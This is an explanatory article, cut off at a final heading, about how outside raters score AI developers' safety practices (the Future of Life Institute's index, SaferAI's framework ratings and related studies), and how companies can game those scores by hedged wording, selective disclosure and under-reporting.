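# Scorecards and self-assessments of AI developers' safety practices, and how they can be gamed

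## What these ratings are and what they rate

In July 2026, a panel of seven outside experts graded nine AI developers on how they handle safety. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The grades appeared in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. AI developers here are the companies that build large general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

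The index is a scorecard, a published rating of several developers on the same list of safety practices. Scorecards often draw on self-assessments, in which a developer answers a fixed set of questions about its own practices. Both exist because almost nobody outside a company knows which tests it ran, what the results were and what it did next. A rating can give outsiders some of that information, but it can also be wrong, either because the raters measured badly or because the company gamed its score.

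### The parts of a rating

The Future of Life Institute's scorecard is meant to measure how responsibly companies develop and deploy advanced AI. Readers easily mistake this rating of a company's conduct for a rating of its products. The Independent captioned its story on an earlier edition as though researchers had rated ChatGPT and Gemini. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) correctly states that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

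Nobody can observe responsibility directly, so the makers choose indicators, which are single practices or disclosures they can look for and score. The July index has 37 of them, grouped into six domains. One covers rewards for outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards, and another covers whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy.

The choice of indicators favours some companies over others. Mistral, the French developer that came last, complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the approach penalises open models, which anyone can download and modify. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator covers protections that stop users from removing a model's safeguards, and a company that gives its model away will struggle to score well on it. But Mistral also had no published safety policy for severe risks and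 did not answer the institute's survey, neither of which has to do with open models.

The institute's staff then gathered documents, news reports, test results and company answers up to 3 June 2026 and arranged them in one grading sheet per domain. To turn this evidence into a score, raters need a rubric, a written rule for what earns each score. A rubric can be nearly mechanical, with a point given only if a document contains a certain item. The July index leaves much more to judgement. In the Risk Assessment domain, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art testing with independent review, a C means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment. A reviewer reads the evidence on six indicators and chooses one letter grade for the domain.

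Weights determine how much each indicator counts. The Future of Life Institute let reviewers weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit, averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averaged the six domains to get the total. A domain with four indicators therefore counts as much as one with ten. If a reviewer gave every indicator in a domain the same importance, each of the four on safety frameworks would make up one twenty-fourth of the total, and each of the ten on information sharing one sixtieth. The way the makers sort indicators into domains therefore affects how much each one counts, whether or not they intend it to.

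The overall grade is convenient, but it leaves out how much a company's grades vary by category. Anthropic's C+ averages grades ranging from a B+ for information sharing to a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks from future systems.

### Promises, disclosures and practices

A score may be based on what a company promises, what it discloses or what it does. These can differ greatly, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which of them produced it.

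Developers make most of their promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models, such as help with building biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. The developer typically names the dangerous capabilities it worries about, sets a threshold for each, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a "High" and a "Critical" level. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) had not.

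Much of what developers disclose about their testing is in system cards, also called model cards, which they publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A system card covers an existing model, unlike a framework, which covers models that may not exist yet. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported treating the model as High but below Critical for biological and chemical risk, and described the tests behind that decision. They included 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group.

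A reader can check whether a system card reports a result for each threshold in the developer's framework, and sometimes it doesn't. The Future of Life Institute found no risk tier in xAI's card for Grok 4.1, although xAI has a framework. A threshold decision can also be less exact than the word "threshold" suggests. When Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.7 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, it relied partly on the qualitative judgement of its own Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to staff and watched how research was going.

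Practice is what happens inside the company. It is what most readers care about and the hardest of these things to score. The July index tries to rate them separately. One domain covers the content of safety frameworks, another covers openness, and the Risk Assessment domain is meant to cover assessments that developers have carried out, not ones they have only announced. But reviewers learn about those assessments largely from system cards, so a grade for practice is in good part a grade for disclosure. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor implementation because companies control what they reveal.

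Testing by outsiders before release is a useful example of a safety practice. The developer gives people who don't work for it access to a model before the public gets it, so that they can look for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. The testers may be firms, nonprofits or governments. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began testing models in November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of those tests.

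A rater can score the promise simply by checking whether the developer has committed to outside testing, for example by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must have independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The developer gets the point when it signs, before any testing takes place.

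To score the disclosure, a rater checks the system card and the company's survey answers for who tested, with what access, for how long, who paid, and who decided what the public would read. OpenAI does well by this measure. It named its testers, said the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks, explained which testers had financial ties to it, and acknowledged that it has the final say over which findings go into its system cards. Anthropic named the UK AI Security Institute as a tester of Opus 4.7 but did not specify the timing or any financial ties.

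A score for practice would depend on how good the testing was, and what OpenAI disclosed would lower its score. Outside testers finished only after OpenAI had put the model into broad use among its own staff, so they left any danger from that use largely unexamined. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had recorded the same timing in a November 2025 evidence sheet. Meta's testers finished before broad internal use, so Meta has the better practice on this point, although OpenAI disclosed more.

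Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, while DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not publicly mentioned any. A disclosure score should put Z.ai ahead of the other three, because only Z.ai said whether it had commissioned any. A practice score would put Z.ai at the bottom, and raters would have to guess about the others. All four received an F for Risk Assessment. That grade also depended on other indicators, so it doesn't prove that the reviewers ignored the difference, but Z.ai got no visible benefit from its honesty.

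### Where the evidence comes from, and what raters compare it with

Raters can work from public documents, from the company's own answers, or from inspection. Public documents are easy to obtain, and anyone can check the rater's reading of them, but the developer wrote most of them and chose what to include. News reports and whistleblowers supply some of the rest. A questionnaire can cover matters that public documents don't, but the company answering it has the most to gain from a good score. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute sent the nine companies 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing, and five replied.

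Inspection, or verification, means that someone outside the company looks at evidence beyond the company's claim, such as test logs, internal records or the model itself. The July index has little of it. Its makers state that they cannot independently verify individual claims and have to assume that official reports are truthful. They also could not rely on other people's checks, because they looked for developers that had hired independent experts to review their internal tests for dangerous capabilities and found no mention of such a review at any of the nine.

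Raters can judge the evidence against a fixed standard, which stays the same however companies behave, or against a peer benchmark, which compares a developer with what other developers do. The July index grades against a fixed standard, so in principle all nine companies could have passed or all nine could have failed. Much of the coverage, though, was about how the companies ranked, which is a peer benchmark.

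A developer's rank can rise because other developers' scores fall. Meta moved from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026, while its score rose from 1.10 out of a possible 4.3 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 1.32 in July. But xAI and Z.ai, which had been ahead of it, both fell below 0.9, so Meta would have reached fourth place even with its old score.

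Fixed standards are hard to find. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards predate today's general-purpose systems and that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. Raters who want a fixed standard largely have to write their own, and a company that dislikes its grade can always dispute that standard. A peer benchmark avoids this dispute but makes the best of a bad group look good. Some developers have written a peer benchmark into their own promises. The July reviewers objected to framework clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when competitors don't apply similar ones.

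### Three ways to distort a score

Gaming is raising a score without a matching improvement in the practice that the score stands for. Suppose a scorecard gives credit for having a whistleblowing policy. A company could publish an excellent one and earn the points while treating employees who raise concerns exactly as before. It wouldn't have to lie, because the scorecard uses the policy as a stand-in for how the company treats those employees.

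Selective disclosure is publishing favourable facts and withholding unfavourable ones, without saying anything false. For example, a developer might run ten tests of its safeguards, find that the model passes seven, and accurately report only those seven in the system card.

Under-reporting is failing to report incidents or weaknesses that a developer has been asked about, has promised to report or is legally required to report. If a developer has promised to report serious incidents, has five in a year and reports two, it has under-reported. Under-reporting breaches an obligation, whereas a company that discloses selectively may be within its rights because nobody asked for what it left out. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because questions are often vague enough for a company to decide that an awkward event falls outside them.

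The Future of Life Institute notes that developers control both the design of their dangerous-capability tests and what they disclose about the results. An alarming result can mean a costly delay to a release, so even people of ordinary honesty have a reason to choose lenient tests or report less than they found.

### Who uses the ratings

Journalists are the most visible users, because a letter grade condenses a hundred pages of evidence into a headline. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, treated the December 2025 edition as a school report that no company would be proud of. News coverage can also get details wrong. The AFP story in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* ranked DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of their positions in the index's own table.

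Business customers can use a scorecard to choose a supplier, which is how eWeek framed the July results. Investors can use one because an accident or a lawsuit at a developer could cost them money, and they otherwise depend on what the company tells them. Legislators can use ratings to see which voluntary promises companies have kept and which might need to be made law. The Future of Life Institute lists policymakers among its intended readers and wants to help them tell real safety measures from empty commitments. Employees and people considering a job offer may care more about the parts on whistleblower protection and the treatment of past dissenters than about the overall rating.

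All of these readers give a company some reason to care about its place, and the institute openly hopes that this reputational pressure will offset the commercial pressure to put profit ahead of safety. It is hard to say how strong the effect is. Max Tegmark, who as the institute's president is not a neutral witness, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and he took the rise in participation since the early days as a sign that they care. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition. Five answered again in July 2026, but xAI was no longer among them. Still, companies would probably not fill in 35 questions if they thought the grades were worthless, and the same pressure that might push a company to improve its practices might also push it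 to improve only its score.

### From 2023 to 2026

These ratings are recent. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 and a second edition in May 2024, scoring developers on openness rather than on safety as such. Also in 2024, leading developers pledged at a summit in Seoul to write safety frameworks, which gave raters a new kind of document to score. The nonprofit SaferAI then rated these frameworks, and the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman ran two websites, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, to track what companies did about catastrophic risk and what they claimed about it. The Future of Life Institute published its first index, covering six companies, in November 2024, and further editions in July and December 2025. In September 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published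 a comparison of developers' answers about their own risk management under a voluntary G7 scheme. By July 2026 SaferAI had updated its framework ratings, and the institute had published a fourth edition of its index, covering nine companies.

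## Scores given to published documents

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, has scored safety frameworks in the most detail. Its study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, based only on what the companies had promised.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

In 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung had already proposed a rubric for grading frameworks on seven criteria, each from A to F, but they did not apply it to any company. Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria such as "robustness" don't specify which practices would satisfy them. They wanted criteria narrow enough for a company to see exactly what it was missing.

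They took theirs from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, and others, who had adapted practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four groups, and each group makes up a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much danger the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model has reached the limit.
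- Risk treatment covers the safeguards.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

Within each group, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they thought each one was.

A framework can get 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A zero means the company didn't mention the subject, 50% means a decent treatment with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. The marks are closer together at the ends because the researchers thought that telling a missing commitment from a barely present one took more precision than separating two middling ones.

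One researcher scored the first three groups and a second scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores to check that the reasoning was sound and that similar passages had received similar scores. Because they were reviewing existing scores, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had scored the frameworks from scratch. But the study gives a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for every score, more than 100,000 words in total. This lets critics dispute any single judgement and gives companies a detailed guide to what they would have to write to score higher.

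The study covers the twelve companies that promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024 and then published one. It leaves out six others, including Mistral, that made the same promise but did not publish one. Cohere therefore has a public score of 8% for its weak framework, while Mistral has no score.

### From a sentence to a percentage

One criterion on the checklist is whether a company has defined, at least in words, its risk tolerance (the maximum risk it is willing to accept) for each type of risk. A company might state this as a number of deaths for biological weapons and as an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, but describing a scenario is enough.

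Meta got the highest mark, 75%, because its framework lists catastrophic outcomes that the company must try to prevent in each area, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. xAI set a more exact threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It got only 50% because it set no tolerance for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those words, and got 10%.

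These marks are defensible, but another rater could easily have given different ones. A list of outcomes to prevent doesn't specify how much risk of those outcomes Meta will accept, which the criterion literally requires. The researchers admit that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage satisfies a checklist.

A neighbouring criterion is much harder to meet, and no company scored above 10% on it. It requires a tolerance that combines the severity of an outcome with its probability, such as a chance of less than 1% a year of more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not specify what probability of such harm it would accept. Almost every company also got zero for explaining how it had arrived at its tolerance.

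Meta's 75% therefore becomes 22% for risk tolerance as a whole, still the highest of the twelve. Meta scores 27% for risk analysis and evaluation, and 21% overall. One good passage barely raises the total score, so a company would have to rewrite much of its framework to game this scorecard.

### The results and the peer ceiling

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI had helped write, was third with 24%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

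These low scores partly reflect the choice of standard. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and note that the industries it draws on have had decades to develop their practices. Even so, all twelve companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators write up their findings independently and without suppression. None scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

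The leading companies' scores barely changed between SaferAI's July 2025 edition and the revised study. Anthropic went from 35% to 34%, Meta from 22% to 21% and xAI from 18% to 16%, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores did not change. Anthropic's 34% is for a May 2025 version of its framework. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, Anthropic replaced that framework on 24 February 2026 with a version that no longer includes its promise to pause unilaterally.

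Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each of the 65 criteria and combining these scores with the usual weights. The result was 51%, which is what a company would score if it copied the best existing passage on every subject and invented nothing.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
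|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The 28% ceiling for risk analysis looks like a mistake. It equals OpenAI's own score, which should only happen if no company beat OpenAI on any criterion in that group. But Meta scored higher on risk tolerance, and G42 scored 90% for describing how secure its models must be at each level of danger, while OpenAI scored 10%. The group's ceiling must be higher than 28%, and every four points added to it would raise the overall ceiling by one point.

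This probably weakens the contrast the researchers draw to explain the gaps. They suggest that companies could improve their governance by borrowing risk committees and auditors from banking or nuclear power, but that nobody may yet know how to do good risk analysis for AI. Their main evidence for the second claim is the low ceiling for risk analysis.

The ceiling is useful as a peer benchmark because a company can't easily argue that a commitment is impossible to make when a competitor has already made it. The commitment may not be practical, though. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Those five may have something to learn from the others, but the researchers also raise the possibility that companies with less capable models can publish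 ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

The 51% ceiling is the score a company would get by copying its competitors' best passages into its own framework and changing nothing else. Like any peer benchmark, it depends on the group, and it falls if the company with the best passage on some subject deletes that passage. Stelling and colleagues recognise that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

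The choice of documents affects the scores too. SaferAI's first edition, in October 2024, covered everything the companies had published, including system cards and research. The group then narrowed its scope to frameworks, partly because companies that publish a lot had an advantage. Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch covered a much wider range of safety practices and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI scores Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since Meta made more such commitments on threat modelling and on monitoring its models after release.

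### "May" and "will"

Under SaferAI's rules, "we may consider" scores lower than "we will" because a framework is supposed to let outsiders judge a company's plans before a danger arises. If the company has only written what it might do, nobody can later show that it broke its word.

Someone at the company can change "may" to "will" in a minute. If that raises the score and nothing else changes, the company has only gamed the score.

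The raters also don't seem to apply the rule consistently. On the criterion for whether a company keeps checking that its safeguards still work, Google DeepMind got the highest mark, 75%, for writing that its safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary" after monitoring. Meta wrote that it *will* update its framework based on what it observes, and got 50%. Anthropic's framework required the company, for its more dangerous models, to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was acceptable, and to set up a process for regular review. These requirements were firmer and more exact than Google DeepMind's passage, but they didn't get a higher mark.

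Stelling and colleagues use this passage elsewhere as an example of the discretionary phrasing that kept Google DeepMind from scoring higher. They also say the company lost marks on this criterion when it replaced "will be updated" with "may be updated" in its third version. If so, the old wording must have scored 90% or 100%, the only marks above 75%. It is hard to see how the new wording could still score higher than Meta's.

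The same thing happened with promises to stop. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were serious and unjustifiable. It got 50%, the same as OpenAI, which committed to halting development at its critical threshold. This may be partly because the scale has no mark between 25% and 50%. Raters also seem to give credit for how explicit a passage is as well as how firm it is, so a detailed statement of what a company may do could score higher than a brief statement of what it will do.

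Firm wording arguably commits a company to more than it seems to. xAI's framework of February 2025 used "would" in places where the August 2025 version has "may", and both xAI and Google DeepMind lost marks for softening their language. Neither company had much reason to remove firm wording if it committed them to nothing, so they presumably thought somebody might hold them to it.

California's SB-53, a law on large AI developers, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes "may" throughout its framework would be difficult to fine. The law therefore gives companies a reason to hedge, while SaferAI's scorecard takes marks away for hedging. Because a firm promise now carries a risk of fines, it is better evidence than it used to be that a company intends to keep it, at least where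 a regulator is likely to enforce it.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores will be too low for a company with good practices but a sparse framework, and too high for one that writes a good framework and then breaks its promises. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart without an independent audit. As an example of a broken promise, the researchers cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a system card after committing to share its test results.

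The scores also show only whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process is any good. A company gets credit for defining a dangerous level of capability even if that level is too high to catch a dangerous model before release, and for hiring an outside auditor even if the auditor knows too little to find anything. Amazon scored 74% for protecting its models from theft, compared with 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI, because it gave nearly three pages of detail, including the names of its encryption standards. Amazon may well have the best security of the three, but it could have earned the higher score just by describing its security more fully.

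The researchers mainly reply that companies ought to publish these commitments. Detailed promises expose a company to legal liability, but the researchers regard this as the accountability that frameworks exist to provide. They conclude that a framework with a low score, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

This is a reasonable defence of scoring frameworks, but the scores still don't measure safety. They are easy to misread that way because the scale describes higher marks by how complete the "implementation" appears, although the raters read only documents. In *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), its report on the July 2025 edition, the news outlet Semafor wrote that a score of 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion.

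### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to score whether companies had kept their promises. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the US government in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous capabilities, reporting models' limitations and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, since a thief could use them to run the model.

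The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the White House's own wording. For each indicator, a company scored one if its public documents contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and zero if not. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Since about half the final scores were ones, two people guessing at random in the same proportions would have agreed about half the time.

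OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Membership itself accounts for a small part of that gap, because it was the main way to earn the point for sharing information about risks.

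The study still measures disclosure more than practice. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves up to the end of 2024, leaving out leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They thought this was fairer because companies could control their scores by choosing what to publish. But most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, so a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence of it and received a zero. The researchers acknowledge this, and argue that companies that make public promises should also show how they keep them.

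The study's yes-or-no scoring avoids the question of whether a passage deserves 50% or 75%, but it creates other problems. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them. Eight of the sixteen companies received full credit because they didn't make models that produce either. Each gained four points this way, as many as Apple earned in the entire study.

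Some points were also easy to get. All sixteen companies received one for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company's other actions contradicted them. They blame the vagueness of the commitments, which don't define "protect children".

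The companies did worst at protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero. The abstract gives the average as 17% and the results section as 22.9%, but only the lower figure can be right. This commitment has three indicators, so the companies could have earned 48 points in total. Of the five that earned any, the top three earned two points each and the other two earned less, so they must have had one each. That makes eight points, or 17%. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep security details private, so some of these zeros may reflect caution. But at least one company met each indicator, so it is possible to publish something.

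### Whether the documents describe the model in use

A system card may not describe the model people are using, though a rater who scores the card assumes that it does. After release, a company can retrain the model, change its hidden instructions, adjust the filters around it or send requests to a different model, all without changing the name that customers see. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title term for undisclosed changes that materially affect how a system behaves.

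Abraham and Bucknall built a scorecard of 29 questions for companies that sell access to their models through an API, the interface that lets other people's software use a model. The questions cover, for example, whether customers can choose a fixed version of a model, whether the company publishes a change log, and whether it states which version its safety tests used. Abraham and Bucknall finalised the rubric before scoring began. One of them scored all the companies, and the other checked whether the evidence justified the scores. When every company failed a question, they searched again for a counterexample.

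The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. Meta came last with 8. The table ranks companies by raw points, but Cohere would come first by percentage, with 62.9% to OpenAI's 62.2%. Cohere's maximum was 35 because two points were for matching the model in a company's chatbot to the one in its API, and it had no comparable chatbot. Cohere is last in SaferAI's ratings but does well here because this scorecard covers different things.

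This scorecard is less vulnerable to clever wording than SaferAI's because some of its questions are about things outsiders can observe directly, such as whether the API offers dated versions of a model. All nine developers offer dated or otherwise versioned names, and a company that didn't would have to change its product to earn the point. Other questions still depend on what companies choose to write in their documentation.

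The developers did well on publishing safety information but badly on connecting it to their products. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, and six compared results between versions. Only two published a central list of the dated version each general model name currently refers to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times, though it recorded at least one of these changes in its public log.

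None of the nine companies published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request is the one that was evaluated for safety. A system card that was complete and accurate when published could therefore earn full marks while describing a model that customers no longer get. Outside researchers could test the models to look for such changes, but Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in ways that may discourage such testing.

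## Grades given by expert panels

A rater who scores a framework passage by passage can miss what the passages mean together. The Future of Life Institute tries to avoid this by giving experts all its evidence on a subject and asking them for a single letter grade. The institute published the fourth edition of its index, Summer 2026, in July.

### Who grades what

The Future of Life Institute picked the nine companies mainly from a public ranking of model capabilities on 11 April 2026, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. It sorted the 37 indicators into six domains:

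- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders, and rewards for people who report weaknesses.
- Current Harms (9) covers results on public safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as well as privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the same four groups of criteria that SaferAI uses. The institute drew on SaferAI's evidence but not its scores.
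- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers a company's legal structure and, in three of the four indicators, whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing (10) covers what companies publish about how their models should behave, which voluntary agreements they have joined, how they report incidents, and how they respond to proposed laws.

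The seven reviewers were volunteers. Five are professors who work on AI, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Robert Trager directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Axios points out that several of them have serious concerns about advanced AI, which may make them strict graders.

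The institute gave the panel its evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect incidents that became public later. It assigned reviewers to the domains they knew, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The sheets also summarised relevant Chinese rules, the EU code of practice and three US state laws. The institute meant these as background and didn't require reviewers to use them as a pass mark.

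### From letters to a score

An A counts as 4.0, a B as 3.0, a C as 2.0, a D as 1.0 and an F as zero. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages these numbers within each domain and then across the six domains.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
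| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
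| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Averaging the letter grades in this table does not reproduce Anthropic's reported score of 2.66. Its six letters are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. The two figures differ because the institute averages the exact domain scores but publishes them only as rounded letters.

Scores in the 2026 AI Safety Index are evidently rounded down to letter grades. For all nine companies, the letters average less than the reported score (0.57 against 0.88 for Z.ai), whereas ordinary rounding would put some companies' averages above their scores and others' below. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives OpenAI's exact score for Risk Assessment as 2.54, which is closer to a B- (2.7) than to the C+ (2.3) in the table.

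Rounding down is a legitimate convention. The institute describes the numbers as grade boundaries, so a company has to reach 2.7 to get a B-. But the convention matters a lot for the headlines, because six of the nine overall grades would have been higher if the institute had rounded to the nearest grade. Anthropic would have received a B-, and OpenAI would have kept the C+ it had in December 2025. (OpenAI's 2.28 is still a C+ in the report's text but a C in its table.) xAI and DeepSeek would have passed with a D-, and only Mistral would have failed.

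One of the report's key findings is that inadequate safety is a global problem, since one American, one Chinese and one European company failed. All nine companies scored low enough to support that claim, but the pattern of one failure per region is a result of rounding.

### What a reviewer can notice

An expert who reads a company's whole safety framework can see when one clause cancels another, even if a checklist has no item for it. For example, a checklist might give a point for a promise to pause development if a model becomes too dangerous. A framework with this promise gets the point even if another clause releases the company from it whenever competitors continue development. The checklist can include an item about such an exception, but only if its makers thought of it beforehand.

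The July reviewers objected that Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. They found that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group, which could easily earn it credit on a checklist, but the company's leadership can override the group. xAI set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but no procedure for how a breach would affect release decisions, so reviewers considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

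Experts can also compare what a company says with what it does. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. They also noted that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, talks publicly about AI risk, but considered the company largely uncooperative on policy.

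Expert judgement would be harder for companies to game than a list of required phrases. A company that adds a good clause and a large exception may pass a checklist, but to fool a panel, it would have to hide the exception from experts looking for it.

The criticism doesn't always show up in the grades, though. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but in the same edition Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ in December to a B-. Because of the rounding, the actual increase may have been tiny. Reviewers may also have thought that other parts of the framework, such as its provisions for outside review, made up for the lost promise. Or most of the panel may have disagreed with that reviewer.

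Discretion also lets a panel apply a standard to one company and overlook it for others. The July edition added an indicator for military use, with evidence on all nine companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, which they criticised for "questionable military engagements". Yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their earlier bans on military use, and xAI had committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints". With a checklist, the raters would have had to score every company on the indicator.

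### Hidden disagreement

The institute keeps individual grades confidential. This may help reviewers to be frank, particularly academics who might want to work with these companies later. But readers can't tell whether a C came from a panel that agreed or from one split between Bs and Ds. The December 2025 edition required at least three reviewers for each domain. The July edition doesn't state a minimum or how many reviewers graded each domain.

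The published figures nevertheless prove some disagreement. Mistral's score of 0.33 means its six domain scores add up to about 2 points. Its D- for Information Sharing accounts for less than 1 of those points, because a D is worth a full point. The rest, roughly a point, must come from the five domains where it got an F.

An F is worth zero and the lowest passing grade is worth 0.7, so a domain score between the two means that at least one reviewer failed the company and at least one passed it. Each of Mistral's F domains can contribute less than 0.7, so at least two of them must have been split this way. The same calculation gives at least two split domains for DeepSeek. In the table, these disagreements about whether a company should pass at all look the same as unanimous Fs.

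The reviewers' comments suggest one reason. On whistleblowing, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation there. The institute could have set a rule in advance on whether a lack of bad news should count in a company's favour. Because it left this to the reviewers, a company's grade depended partly on who graded it.

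### What the institute says it cannot see

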